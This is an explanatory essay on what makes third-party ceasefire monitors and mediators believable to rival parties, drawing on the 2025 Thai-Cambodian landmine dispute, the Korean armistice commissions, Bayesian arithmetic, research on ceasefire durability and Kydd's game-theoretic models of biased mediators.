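# What makes third-party monitors credible to rival parties, and how they lose it

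## What third-party monitors do and what makes a report believable

A third-party monitor is a person or body outside a dispute that observes whether the parties keep an agreement and reports what it finds. Governments and armed groups have invited monitors to watch ceasefires, elections and weapons sites, and companies hire them to check accounts. The parties need monitors because each side has reason to hide its own breaches and exaggerate the other's, so neither can take the other's word.

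A dispute over a landmine on the border between Thailand and Cambodia illustrates this. In late October 2025 the two countries signed a US-brokered truce in Malaysia, with observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional bloc they both belong to. On 10 November a mine wounded Thai soldiers in Si Sa Ket province. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying it, suspended the truce and demanded an apology, according to The Star's *Asean to look into landmine incident as Thai-Cambodia rift escalates* (2025). Thailand also called off the release of 18 Cambodian soldiers, and Cambodia denied the accusation, according to Asia News Network's *Cambodia rejects Thai claims of new landmines amid Peace Accord suspension*. Cambodia said the mine had been there since the civil war of the 1970s and 1980s, according to The Nation's *Cambodia denies laying new landmines* (2025). Neither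 government would accept the other's word on where the mine came from.

Within days, Malaysia's foreign minister said that a regional team had reported new mines at the site. On 24 November the Thai armed forces announced that the ASEAN observers had confirmed newly laid PMN-2 anti-personnel mines, and the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs publicised the result in its *Press Release on the Findings of the ASEAN Observer Team* (2025). ASEAN had one team in Thailand and another in Cambodia, and the announcement cited only the team in Thailand. A Cambodian military expert, in remarks on the blog Khmer Circle (2025), replied that a report counts only if both teams produce it together. Thai officers also distrusted the team in Cambodia. The Cambodia Daily's *ASEAN observers halt ceasefire verification in Pursat after weapon blast* describes a Thai marine commander dismissing as fakes the observers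 whom Cambodian officials had brought to the border on 19 November. By July 2026, analysts cited in Beltran's *Asean monitors* (2026) feared that the monitors would merely validate each side's propaganda.

The observers may well have been right about the mines, but they lacked credibility. A monitor's credibility is the degree to which its report changes what a party believes, especially when the report goes against that party's interest or expectation.

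### Observing, checking and assigning blame

Monitoring is continuing observation of whether the parties comply. *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), a handbook from the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA), distinguishes between passive and active monitoring. Passive monitors collect reports but have little or no means of testing them, while active monitors have people and equipment for checking. Early in a ceasefire, when trust is low and access poor, the parties may allow only passive monitoring.

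Verification is narrower than monitoring. It means checking whether a particular claim or reported incident is true, such as whether an army has pulled back its heavy guns. A small team of technical specialists usually does this, whereas monitoring takes many observers over a wide area. *Ceasefire Verification and Monitoring*, a lesson by the Public International Law and Policy Group (PILPG), gives the Philippines as a case of monitoring without verification and Northern Ireland as a case of verification without monitoring.

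Attribution is a finding of which party committed a violation. According to the UN department, monitors or verifiers first establish that an incident happened and broke the agreement. Investigators may then look into who was responsible, and they usually hand their results to an oversight body that assigns the blame. In the Thai case, the age of the mine was a matter for verification, while a finding that Cambodian soldiers laid it would be attribution. The presence of a new mine does not by itself prove that they did.

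Mediation is a different job from monitoring. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines mediation as helping rivals, with their consent, to prevent, manage or resolve a conflict through agreements they can both accept. One person or state can do both jobs, but the roles conflict. A mediator who publicly reports a violation may wreck the talks, but keeping quiet to save them is poor monitoring. PILPG treats this as a conflict of interest.

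People often confuse neutrality, impartiality and bias. Neutrality means having no stake in which side gains. Impartiality means applying the same rules to all sides, whatever the monitor prefers. Bias is a preference for one side's success, whether or not it distorts the reports. An observer who privately wants the government to prevail over the rebels, yet logs every government violation, is biased but impartial.

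People in the field use "neutral" and "impartial" less consistently. *The ethics of neutrality in international mediation* (2025) describes the conventional view of neutrality as absence of bias and equal distance from the parties. UN officials insist that impartiality is different from neutrality, because the organisation expects its staff to uphold certain principles and so not to stand aside when a party breaks them. The UN's peacekeeping principles compare a peacekeeper to a good referee, who is impartial but still penalises fouls. Diplomats have also accepted a much weaker definition of neutrality. The signatories of the Korean armistice counted as "neutral" any nation whose combat forces had not taken part in the war, which let each side nominate states from its own camp.

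### The main forms of monitor

An international observer mission is a group of outsiders, usually unarmed, directed by a body such as the UN. The UN's military observer group in India and Pakistan, for example, dates from 1949; the two countries coordinate with it but hold no seats in it. Observers watch, investigate and report, though the public often expects them to stop attacks too. Cedric de Coning, a research professor at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, points out in Global Observatory's *What Would It Take for a Ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine* that no ceasefire operation so far has had a mandate to use force to keep the two sides from attacking each other.

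A joint commission seats the parties' own representatives, often under an outside chair, to review reported violations. A party finds it harder to reject information that its own officers helped to gather. But according to de Coning, the parties tend to carry on the conflict inside the commission, withholding or manipulating information and disputing every issue. An outside member can help break deadlocks, and in some agreements has the deciding vote. Some commissions have no outside member, such as Myanmar's ceasefire committee of 2015, which brought together the army, ethnic armed organisations and civil society but gave international third parties no role.

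The *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953), which halted the Korean War, set up both a joint commission and a panel of states that each side helped to choose. The joint commission had five officers from each side and no chairman. The panel, called the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, had the main task of checking that neither side brought in reinforcements or additional weapons. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia.

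The negotiators applied this balance at every level. Every inspection team drew half its officers from each pair of states, and even a sub-team of two had one from each. The panel could act only when equal numbers from both pairs were present. Ten teams were stationed at named ports of entry, five on each side of the line, and ten mobile teams stood by to visit other places where someone had reported a violation. Either side's senior officer could request such a visit without the other's agreement, but neither side's requests could take up more than half the mobile teams. Inspectors could count aircraft and weapons but had no right to examine secret designs.

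These rules gave each side monitors it had picked, but with two members from each camp and no fifth, the panel had no built-in way to settle a disagreement between them. Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission* records that the separate commission for prisoners of war had the same four states plus India as chair.

A technical inspectorate is a standing body of specialists that checks physical facts against what a party has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the best-known example. Its inspectors measure and seal nuclear material and compare what they find with the state's accounts. Technical inspectorates answer narrower questions than ceasefire monitors do, and they rely more on instruments and samples than on witnesses.

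A private auditor is a firm or specialist that checks a company's accounts or practices against a standard and reports to outsiders such as shareholders. The company being audited commonly pays the fee, so outsiders may wonder how freely the auditor would report bad news, even if it has excellent access and strong technical skills.

### Honesty and the ability to see

In all these forms, a report is believable only if the monitor is willing to report what it finds and has the capacity to detect violations, which takes access, staff, skill, equipment and money. De Coning applies similar tests to a possible ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides would have to trust the monitor to be neutral and capable of professional verification. President Zelensky had suggested using American satellites and drones. It is unclear whether Russia would trust the United States, which arms Ukraine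 and supplies it with intelligence. Cloud and bad weather also block some sensors, and the proposal seemed to include no way to investigate incidents on the ground along a front of about 2,000 kilometres.

Each party makes these judgements for itself, without access to the monitor's private intentions, so one party can find a mission credible while the other finds it worthless. *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* (Potter, 2004), a paper for mediators, warns that being even-handed and appearing even-handed are not always the same, and ranks the appearance as the most important quality of a ceasefire monitoring force.

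Whether evidence makes a report believable also depends on which doubt a party has. After the mine incident, the Thai government stressed the observers' technical care, saying they had verified the coordinates of all the mine locations, according to the Thai Government Public Relations Department's *Summary of Press Briefing on Thai-Cambodian Border Situation on 26 November 2025* (2025). This is evidence of the observers' capacity, but it doesn't answer the Cambodian expert's complaint, which was about who had issued the finding.

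Sometimes the two doubts are hard to separate. In June 2026 the Thai army led a 13-member delegation, which included Thai representatives, to a mine site and places with war damage (The Nation, *Thailand opens border area to ASEAN observers near Preah Vihear*, 2026). In August Cambodian officials arranged for the other team to see trenches and barbed wire, which the officials blamed on Thai forces (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *ASEAN Observer Team Inspects Unlawful Thai Military Positions in Oddar Meanchey Province*, 2026). Every observer on both trips could have been honest, but if the host picks the sites, even an honest team may see only the violations the host wants it to see.

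### How much a report should change a party's mind

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, is a way to quantify this. How far someone should revise a belief after new evidence depends on how likely that evidence would be if the belief were true, compared with how likely it would be if the belief were false.

Suppose a party thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has cheated, and the monitor catches 80% of violations, reports all that it catches and never raises a false alarm. (These figures are invented; real parties rarely have such exact ones.) In 1,000 such situations, the rival would cheat in 200 and comply in 800. The monitor would catch 160 of the 200 violations and miss 40, so it would report no violation in 840 cases. The rival would have cheated in 40 of those 840 cases, or about 5%, so a report of no violation lowers the party's suspicion from 20% to about 5%.

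The table repeats the count for less trustworthy monitors, and then for monitors that accuse the rival of cheating.

| What the party believes about the monitor | What it reports | Cases where the rival cheated | Cases where the rival complied | Belief that the rival cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, hides nothing | No violation | 40 | 800 | about 5% |
| Catches 80%, 50% chance of hiding what it catches | No violation | 120 | 800 | 13% |
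| Catches 10%, hides nothing | No violation | 180 | 800 | about 18% |
| Catches 80%, false alarms in 2% of compliant cases | Violation | 160 | 16 | about 91% |
| Catches 80%, false alarms in 30% of compliant cases | Violation | 160 | 240 | 40% |

In the second row, the monitor is as skilled as before, but the party suspects that it would withhold half of what it finds. Another 80 cases of cheating then end in a clean report, and suspicion falls only to 13%. In the third row, nobody doubts the monitor's honesty, but it sees so little that a clean report is almost no evidence of compliance, and suspicion stays near 18%.

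For clean reports the general formula is short. Let *p* be the party's initial suspicion, *d* the chance that the monitor detects a violation and *h* the chance that it honestly reports one that it has detected. With no false alarms,

P(cheated, given a clean report) = *p*(1 − *dh*) / [*p*(1 − *dh*) + (1 − *p*)]

Honesty and detection affect the credibility of a clean report only through their product, *dh*. A clean report from a monitor that detects 80% of violations and hides half of those it detects is exactly as credible as one from a wholly honest monitor that detects 40%. Suspected bias and weak capacity weaken a clean report in the same way, by raising the chance that a violation occurred and went unreported.

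Strength in either detection or honest reporting therefore cannot make up for much weakness in the other. If the suspect monitor had perfect sensors but might still hide half of what it detected, the party's suspicion would drop only from 13% to 11%. More drones would do little to reassure a party that doubts the people who interpret the images.

Accusations differ in that false alarms matter most. A false alarm can be an honest mistake, such as taking an old mine for a new one, or an invention. The party began by thinking compliance four times as likely as cheating, so there are many innocent cases that could produce a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 2%, an accusation raises the party's belief in cheating to about 91%. If the rate is 30%, that belief rises only to 40%, and the party should still think the rival more likely innocent than guilty. An accusation from the rival's own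 friend can be persuasive because a friend has little motive to invent one. Formal models of biased mediators explore this possibility.

The calculation leaves out deterrence. If the monitor's presence discourages cheating, the initial 20% should be lower. Finding out whether monitored ceasefires last longer requires a statistical comparison with unmonitored ones, which Bayes' rule can't replace.

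The same arithmetic shows why the Cambodian demand for a joint report made sense. Suppose a neutral government thinks each ASEAN team has an 80% chance of detecting a violation and, because of who its host is, a 30% chance of raising a false alarm. After an accusation from one team, that government would put the chance of cheating at 40%. If both teams must agree, and they err independently, 1,000 cases that include 200 violations would produce 128 true accusations and 72 false ones, so the chance of cheating after an accusation rises to 64%. The Korean negotiators had a similar rule. Inspection teams reported as a whole, and anything from an individual member counted "as information only". But requiring both teams to sign lets either one block a true finding. The number of violations that end without an accusation rises from 40 to 72, and the chance of cheating after a clean report rises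 from about 7% to 9%.

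## Deciding whether a monitor can help

Even when both sides believe a monitor, they may go back to fighting, so anyone deciding whether to send one needs to know what difference it could make. According to Verjee's *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring* (2025), most research on this question starts from the work of the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna. Fortna proposed that monitoring could make a ceasefire last by reducing each side's uncertainty about the other, keeping accidents from escalating, and making violations more damaging to the side that commits them. A monitor might also give leaders political cover for holding back.

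### How a monitor could make an agreement last

Two sides that both intend to comply may still prepare for war because neither can be sure the other will comply. A monitor's reports can reduce that fear. Agreeing to monitoring is also some evidence of good faith, since a party that plans to cheat has more to lose by letting observers in. But information reassures only when the news is good. Verjee cites work by Dan Lindley arguing that greater transparency doesn't necessarily build confidence between enemies. An accurate report that one side is moving artillery towards the front gives the other a good reason to do the same.

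Accidents are a different problem, because a soldier may fire without orders and the other side can't tell this from the start of an offensive. *Understanding Ceasefires* (Bara, Clayton and Rustad, 2021) describes a study by Claudia Wiehler of two ceasefires in Mindanao, in the southern Philippines. Wiehler argues that a party that wants to keep a ceasefire has to punish violations enough to discourage more of them, but not so much that the agreement collapses. The Mindanao cases show how mistaken or excessive retaliation can escalate the violence. A monitor can help by establishing what happened, but it has to do so before the other side retaliates. Thailand had already suspended its truce with Cambodia when its armed forces announced the ASEAN observers' finding about the mines.

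Monitors can increase the consequences of cheating, but they rarely impose them themselves. *Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021) reports on four workshops that brought together more than 200 practitioners, officials, researchers and others. Participants stressed that a monitor's reports often change little unless violators face political, economic or reputational consequences. Someone else, such as an ally or an aid donor, has to impose these.

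A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a party would gain *G* by cheating, and outsiders would impose a penalty *C* if the monitor reported it. With *d* and *h* again standing for the chances of detection and honest reporting, monitoring deters cheating that nobody else would expose when

*dhC* > *G*

Suppose the gain from cheating is 10, the penalty is 50 and the product *dh* is 40%. The expected penalty is then 20, so cheating isn't worth it. If outside governments start to ignore the monitor's reports and the penalty falls to 5, cheating is worth it even under a perfect monitor, so better sensors won't deter it.

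Political cover matters most to leaders who would rather not retaliate. A president who holds fire after an attack may look weak to voters or to the army. A pending investigation gives the president a public reason to wait, and a finding that the attack was an accident gives a reason not to respond at all. This cover depends on the leader's own public respecting the monitor. Its effect is hard to study because a leader who uses a monitor as an excuse is unlikely to admit it.

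Monitors may do some good even when their credibility is in doubt. In Nepal, a committee monitored the code of conduct that accompanied the 2006 ceasefire. According to the Peace Science Digest, it helped sustain the ceasefire despite a "lack of perceived impartiality, resources and diversity". Bara and colleagues describe research by Margaux Pinaud, who found that civil society monitors there improved communication between and within the warring parties and raised public awareness of the ceasefire. Monitors can do both without either side accepting their verdict on who broke the rules.

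### What the statistics show

Fortna's main study of ceasefires, which covered wars between states from 1946 to 1998, found that ceasefires with monitoring tended to last longer. She combined statistical analysis with detailed cases of Israel and Syria and of India and Pakistan. She also argued that ceasefires become more effective as the parties add more safeguards, including peacekeepers, monitors and demilitarised zones. About twenty years later, Govinda Clayton and Valerie Sticher found that monitoring was also associated with longer ceasefires in civil wars. In 2025 Clayton described the presence of third-party monitors as the factor most strongly correlated with how long ceasefires last.

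Verjee, who reviews these studies, gives the direction of the association but not its size, so a mediator can't use his review to estimate how many extra months of peace monitoring might bring. He also doubts how well Fortna's results apply to recent wars, which involve more armed groups and fewer traditional UN observer missions. He mainly objects that her statistics treat monitoring as either present or absent, so a few observers without vehicles would count the same as a large mission with drones.

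Teams at ETH Zurich and the Peace Research Institute Oslo built the Civil Conflict Ceasefire dataset, which records more than 2,000 ceasefires in civil wars between 1989 and 2020. Bara and colleagues describe it as the first comprehensive global dataset of its kind. About 70% of the ceasefires have no provisions for monitoring or verification. The remaining 30% overstates how common monitoring is, because some agreements call for monitors who never arrive.

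It is hard to measure what monitors achieve by comparing monitored ceasefires with the many unmonitored ones. The dataset defines a ceasefire as any arrangement in which a party commits to stop fighting temporarily or permanently, including humanitarian pauses, some of which last only hours. Bosnia alone had at least 68 recorded ceasefires. Nobody sends an observer mission to a truce that will end the next day, so monitored ceasefires would probably last longer on average even if the monitors did nothing.

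### Easy cases and hard cases

Governments don't assign monitors at random, which creates a selection problem. Monitors look more useful than they are if governments send them mostly where peace would have lasted anyway, and useless or even harmful if governments send them mostly to the most dangerous places.

Imagine 200 ceasefires, of which 100 are easy to keep and 100 are hard. Without a monitor, 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones would survive for five years. A monitor raises both figures by 10 percentage points, to 90% and 50%. There are enough monitors for 100 of the 200. The table shows what a researcher would see by comparing all the monitored ceasefires with all the unmonitored ones.

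| Where the 100 monitors go | Monitored ceasefires that survive | Unmonitored ceasefires that survive | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy cases, 20 hard | 82% | 48% | +34 points |
| 50 easy cases, 50 hard | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| 20 easy cases, 80 hard | 58% | 72% | −14 points |

The monitors help equally in every row. In the first row, the raw comparison makes their effect look more than three times as large as it is, and in the last it makes them appear to cause wars.

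A researcher who knows which cases are hard can solve this by comparing monitored with unmonitored cases separately among the easy ones and the hard ones. Among the easy cases, 90% survive with a monitor and 80% without. Among the hard cases, 50% survive with a monitor and 40% without. Both comparisons give the true effect of 10 percentage points, regardless of how the monitors are split between easy and hard cases.

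Fortna took a similar approach in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), which examined the aftermath of civil wars. She first studied where peacekeepers go and found that they tended to go to the harder cases, so a raw comparison would understate their value. After controlling for factors that could influence both their deployment and the difficulty of keeping the peace, she found that peacekeepers do help peace to last. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for monitors because, as Bara and colleagues point out, many peacekeepers also protect civilians, deliver aid and reform police forces, and any of these could account for some of the benefit.

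For ceasefire monitors, the bias may well be in the opposite direction. They need the parties' consent, and parties that intend to keep a ceasefire are presumably more willing to give it. Buchanan and colleagues observe that monitoring is often most needed where it is least workable. If so, monitors work disproportionately in the easier cases, and the correlation between monitoring and lasting ceasefires overstates the monitors' effect.

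Statistical controls can remove this bias only when researchers can measure what makes a case easy. They can measure some of it, such as the type of conflict. Bara and colleagues describe a study in which Kolby Hanson found that long truces occurred in more than a third of separatist conflicts between 1989 and 2015 but were rare in conflicts over control of the central government. A fair comparison should therefore match separatist wars with other separatist wars. But a leader's private intention to keep or break an agreement is much harder to measure, and it probably matters more.

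Timing can also make monitoring look more effective than it is. Missions take a while to set up, so a ceasefire that collapses in its first week will usually do so before any monitor arrives. If researchers count it as unmonitored, monitored ceasefires will seem to last longer partly because they had to survive until monitors arrived. Researchers can avoid this by comparing monitored and unmonitored ceasefires that have already lasted equally long, or by classifying agreements by whether the text promises monitoring.

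These studies make it more likely than not that monitoring helps on average, since the association holds for conflicts both between and within states. They are weak evidence of how much it helps, especially for a particular ceasefire whose parties may not want it to last.

### How monitoring can prompt violations

Verjee advised the mediators in South Sudan and worked with its ceasefire monitors before he became an academic researcher. He accepts that ceasefires with monitors generally last longer, but argues in *Theorizing conflict opponent noncompliance from ceasefire monitoring* (Cooperation and Conflict, 2025) that even credible monitors can give the parties four new reasons to use violence. The article is purely theoretical. The closest evidence comes from his related studies of missions in Kosovo, South Sudan and Ukraine, and it supports some of the four reasons better than others.

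The first mechanism is signalling, in which a party uses an attack to send a message once monitors are watching. A monitor's report could alert foreign governments to a skirmish in a remote valley that might otherwise go unnoticed. An armed group might attack to show that it can still fight, or that it rejects the terms on offer. In his research on Kosovo and South Sudan, Verjee found that monitors' reports set specific expectations and deadlines, which gave the parties clear opportunities to comply or to defy them. That makes signalling plausible, though it doesn't establish that a given attack was a signal.

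Parties may also use violence to influence how monitors work. Shooting in one district could draw observers away from another, and making a road dangerous could keep them off it. Verjee reports that monitors sometimes changed how they reported after the parties criticised them or restricted their access. This shows that monitors respond to pressure, as these tactics require, but not that anyone staged violence to exploit this. Violence can also interrupt a mission. The ASEAN observers in Cambodia's Pursat province halted their verification after a weapon blast, whatever its cause.

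The third mechanism, testing what the monitors can detect, has the best support. A party that wants to know what monitors can see may have to break a rule and wait for the report. Verjee and Sticher studied the Special Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, which the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) ran until 2022. It was the most technologically advanced ceasefire monitoring mission up to that time, using cameras and drones as well as patrols. The technology let monitors see more but had little effect on how well the parties complied.

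Verjee argues that the equipment also created new kinds of violation. Fighters will shoot at a camera more readily than at a person, so they could interfere with monitoring more easily. They also had an incentive to find out how good the surveillance was, so that they could use violence where the cameras weren't working and the mission had to rely on people. Practising against the monitors' equipment could also improve military skills that a party might later use against its enemy. In the deterrence model, a party that discovers where *d* is low can cheat there and face a smaller expected penalty.

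The last mechanism is what Verjee calls checking for audience costs, which are the legitimacy or support a party loses when outsiders learn what it has done. A party may commit a minor violation to see how the monitors and their backers react. If nothing happens, it learns that a larger one may be safe. A party that tried this in South Sudan would have been encouraged to go further, since even serious violations there had no meaningful consequences, as Buchanan and colleagues note. But a party that expects no punishment might attack for ordinary military reasons rather than to test how others react.

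All of this evidence is weakest on motive. Verjee drew on more than 100 interviews, mostly with former monitors, along with archives and published reports. Monitors can describe an attack on a camera, but they usually have to infer why someone ordered it. Verjee leaves it to future research to determine how common such violations are and how much damage they do.

His argument is compatible with the statistics, because the studies of durability measure whether a ceasefire lasted, not how many shots people fired during it. A ceasefire can survive for years even if monitoring provokes additional small violations. If monitoring does make ceasefires last longer, that benefit is net of any such harm. The more useful lesson for mission planners is that early, minor violations may be tests, and that the mission's backers should decide in advance how to respond to them.

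### When practitioners advise against monitors

Participants in the workshops that Buchanan and colleagues describe were mostly concerned with the parties' commitment. Monitoring normally requires parties that want to maintain the ceasefire and expect the peace process to make progress. One speaker said that outsiders often "care more about the ceasefire than the parties" and push them into agreements they aren't ready to sign. The parties can then use a rushed or imposed monitoring system to trade blame, and end up with less confidence in negotiations than they had before.

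The UN sent a mission to the port city of Hodeidah in Yemen to support a 2018 agreement between the government and the Houthi movement. According to Bara and colleagues, Júlia Palik found that the mission had some success but largely failed to stop the violence. Palik attributed this to a poor agreement, a difficult environment, the mission's close ties to the mediator and the parties' weak commitment to the process. A larger mission might have coped better with the environment, but it could not have made the parties more committed.

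Commitment is hard to judge and can change. Mediators and parties may disagree about whether the time is right, and a party may misread its opponent or split into factions. Support may fade after the parties sign but before the first observers arrive. Sponsors often can't simply end a mission when this happens, so they should be more cautious about starting one.

Practitioners recognise one reason to monitor parties that aren't ready for peace, which is to keep a war from spreading. In June 2021, eight months before Russia's full-scale invasion, Buchanan and colleagues gave the OSCE mission in Ukraine as the best example of such containment. The invasion doesn't prove the mission had been useless until then. But sponsors who choose containment should say so from the start, since they can't expect the mission to build trust or bring a settlement closer.

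Monitoring may also be impractical because there is no money for a mission or the ceasefire is too short to justify one. The workshop report suggests starting with more modest aims, such as calming individual disputes, and relying on local communities and civil society.

Afghanistan had several arrangements of this kind before the end of 2020, when a monitored national ceasefire was not achievable. In Zurmat district, Taliban groups agreed not to start attacks for ten days during the 2020 wheat harvest. They didn't announce the agreement, which helped them avoid controversy and reduced the risk of disruption. During the earlier period of Taliban rule, local ceasefires gave vaccination teams safe access to contested areas. In Musa Qala in 2006, tribal elders negotiated separately with the Taliban and the provincial government to end the fighting around the district centre.

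## Choosing between a neutral and a partial third party

Rivals who want outside help usually say they want a neutral third party, and many practitioners agree. Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina in 1982, wrote that an honest broker "must, above all, be neutral". After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, Haig sent an envoy to warn its leader, General Galtieri, that the British would fight to get them back. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight," and ignored the warning, which was accurate.

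In 1999 a similar warning seems to have worked. While NATO was bombing Serbia over its treatment of the Kosovo Albanians, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Andrew Kydd, in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), argues that Milosevic believed the Russians because they were on his side. Haig, by contrast, said he sympathised with the British.

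Kydd uses the two cases to introduce a theory, and they are weak evidence for it. He cites Andrew Stigler, who argued that Russia's preferences had moved away from Milosevic's by then and that the invasion threat mattered little. Milosevic had also lived through weeks of bombing, which gave him a reason to fear NATO no matter who delivered the message.

### Why a mediator who wants peace has a reason to lie

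In Kydd's model, one party is content with the status quo but doesn't know whether its rival would fight to change it. The mediator speaks to the contented party, so it is called the listener here.

The game begins with chance setting the rival's cost of fighting. A "strong" rival has low costs and would rather fight than accept the status quo, while a "weak" one would back down. The mediator then gets some information about the rival's type, perhaps from its own intelligence service, but this information may be wrong. The mediator tells the listener that the rival is strong or weak. Economists call such a message cheap talk because sending it carries no penalty and the mediator offers no proof. Finally, the listener proposes a settlement, and the rival accepts it or fights.

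A party that thinks its rival is strong will concede more, which makes war less likely. A mediator can therefore always reduce the risk of war by telling a party that its rival is strong, even when the mediator believes the rival is weak.

An invented example shows how this affects the mediator's credibility. The listener can make a high demand or a modest one. A high demand gives the listener a payoff of 80 if the rival is weak, but leads to war and a payoff of 20 if the rival is strong. Either kind of rival accepts a modest demand, which gives the listener 50. The listener initially puts the chance that the rival is weak at 60%. The mediator's information is right 90% of the time, and a war would lower the mediator's payoff by 40.

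In 1,000 such disputes, the rival would be weak in 600 and strong in 400. The mediator's information would indicate a weak rival in 580 cases, 540 of them correctly, and a strong rival in 420, 360 of them correctly. The table shows the result of each message if the listener believed it. The friendly mediator in the last column receives the same payoff as the listener, minus 40 if war breaks out.

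| What the mediator's information suggests | What it tells the listener | Listener's demand | Chance of war | Payoff to a mediator who wants only peace | Payoff to a friendly mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is weak | "Weak" (honest) | High | 7% | −3 | 73 |
| Rival is weak | "Strong" (a lie) | Modest | 0% | 0 | 50 |
| Rival is strong | "Strong" (honest) | Modest | 0% | 0 | 50 |
| Rival is strong | "Weak" (a lie) | High | 86% | −34 | −6 |

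The mediator who wants only peace does best by saying "strong" in both situations. The listener can work this out, so it ignores the message and keeps its original estimate. At 60%, a high demand is worth 56 on average, against 50 for a modest one, so the listener makes the high demand and war follows in 40% of cases.

The friendly mediator does best by telling the truth in both situations. It would readily say that the rival was weak, so the listener can believe it when it says the rival is strong. War then breaks out in only 4% of cases, and the listener's average payoff rises from 56 to 65. The peace-loving mediator would also be better off if it could commit to telling the truth, since its expected loss from war would fall from 16 to 1.6.

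A mediator who favours the rival has even more reason to call the rival strong, which was Haig's difficulty in Buenos Aires.

### How friendly the mediator has to be

The mediator in the example will be honest if it values the listener's payoff at least a little over a tenth as much as the listener does. But the more the mediator itself would lose from war, the more it must value the listener's payoff to stay honest. If it would lose 400 instead of 40, it would lie to prevent war even if it valued the listener's payoff as much as the listener does. A close ally with troops in the path of the fighting might be in this position.

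Kydd's own version lets the parties divide the prize in any proportion. The mediator gets *βx* from a settlement that gives the listener a share *x*, and *βp* − *c* from a war, where *p* is the listener's chance of winning and *c* is the mediator's cost of war. The bias *β* is zero for a mediator with no preference between settlements, positive for one who favours the listener, and negative for one who favours the rival.

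The mediator is honest only if *β* falls within a certain range. A *β* of 1 means the mediator cares about the division as much as the listener does. With the values Kydd uses in his charts, where the mediator's information is right 60% of the time, his formulas put the range at about 0.78 to 1.38. Below that range, the mediator calls weak rivals strong to keep the peace. Above it, the mediator wants the listener to win so much that it calls strong rivals weak, encouraging a gamble the listener would refuse if it knew the truth.

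Better information makes this much easier. If the mediator were right 90% of the time, with everything else unchanged, the lower limit would fall to about 0.17. A well-informed mediator can admit that a rival looks weak with less fear of starting a war by mistake.

Kydd points out that the people who know most about a party are often its friends. Haig's long association with British officials helped him judge British resolve, but it also made the Argentines doubt him. A useful mediator is a friend of the party receiving the information and knows the other side well, and few candidates meet both conditions.

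Kydd (2002), in a draft of *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a resolute party should welcome a mediator who favors its opponent, because only the opponent's friend can convince the opponent that the party will fight. An irresolute party has more to fear from an informed mediator, but may accept one anyway if refusing would make it look weak.

### When the parties need to trust each other

In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd (2006) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different problem. Two parties may both prefer peace to war and still refuse to disarm, because each fears that the other will take advantage. A mediator biased towards one side can't reassure them, and neither can one that cares only about cooperation. A mediator with moderate views on the disputed issue can, provided that it isn't too averse to conflict.

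In *The Honest Broker*, an earlier draft by Kydd (2005), each party cooperates or defects. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A party that defects while the other cooperates gets *b*, and its victim loses something. A trustworthy party has a *b* of 1 or less, so it would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it. An untrustworthy party has a *b* above 1. The mediator knows something about how each side behaved in the past and has to decide whether to vouch for that side.

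Suppose party A has a poor record, and the mediator thinks there is only a 20% chance that A would keep its word. Party B will cooperate if the mediator vouches for A and will otherwise refuse the deal. The mediator gains 10 if both cooperate and nothing if B refuses. (These numbers are also invented.)

Suppose A is 20% likely to keep its word, and a mediator gains 10 if A and B cooperate. A mediator who cares only about cooperation loses nothing if A cheats, so it expects to gain 2 by vouching for A and would vouch for anyone. A friend of A who also gains 5 when A exploits B has a stronger reason to vouch, with an expected gain of 6. But a moderate mediator, who wants a fair division and would lose 30 if either side exploited the other, expects to lose 22 by vouching for A, so it warns B instead. It would vouch only for a party it thought at least 75% likely to keep its word, so B can believe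 it when it does vouch.

A moderate mediator would also lie if it were desperate for a deal. If it valued cooperation at 200 instead of 10, vouching for A would be worth 16 to it despite the risk.

### Reputation as a reason for honesty

A mediator who expects to work again has something to lose by vouching for cheats. In the example, suppose B and other future clients stop listening to the mediator whenever a party the mediator vouched for turns out to cheat. A mediator who cares only about cooperation will be honest about A if the resulting loss exceeds 2.5. For a mediator who is A's friend, the loss must exceed 7.5, or 52.5 if the friend gains 50 from A's cheating instead of 5.

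Kydd therefore concludes that a concern for reputation can overcome only a limited amount of bias or indifference to the issue. Reputation also deters lying only if the parties discover the lie. A mediator who is close to retirement, or whose mistakes stay secret, has less reason to protect its reputation. An auditor can face conflicting incentives, because it may want investors to think it honest and clients to think it agreeable.

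Reputation can help with warnings about resolve too. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* (Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, 2011) extends Kydd's 2003 model by adding a penalty for mediators caught lying. If exposure is likely enough, even a mediator who wants only peace will tell the truth. In the first example, that mediator loses about 2.8 by admitting that a rival looks weak. With a 10% chance of exposure and a penalty of 30, it would lose 3 on average by lying, which is just enough to make honesty worthwhile.

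### Which problem a monitor faces

The two models lead to different conclusions about bias because the mediator provides different information in each. In the 2003 model, the mediator tells one party whether its rival would fight, and only that party has to believe it. In the 2006 model, the mediator says whether a party would honour a deal, and both parties need reassurance. A's friend might give A honest warnings about B, but B would have no reason to trust the friend's assurances about A.

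Writers on this subject also define bias differently. Kydd compares his 2003 results with those of Robert Rauchhaus, who found that neutral mediators could be credible about resolve. Rauchhaus counted a mediator as neutral if its preferred outcome lay between the two possible settlements, while Kydd had counted it as unbiased only if it didn't care which settlement the parties chose. The two results are compatible because a mediator that wants a compromise has a stake in the terms, unlike one that just wants an agreement.

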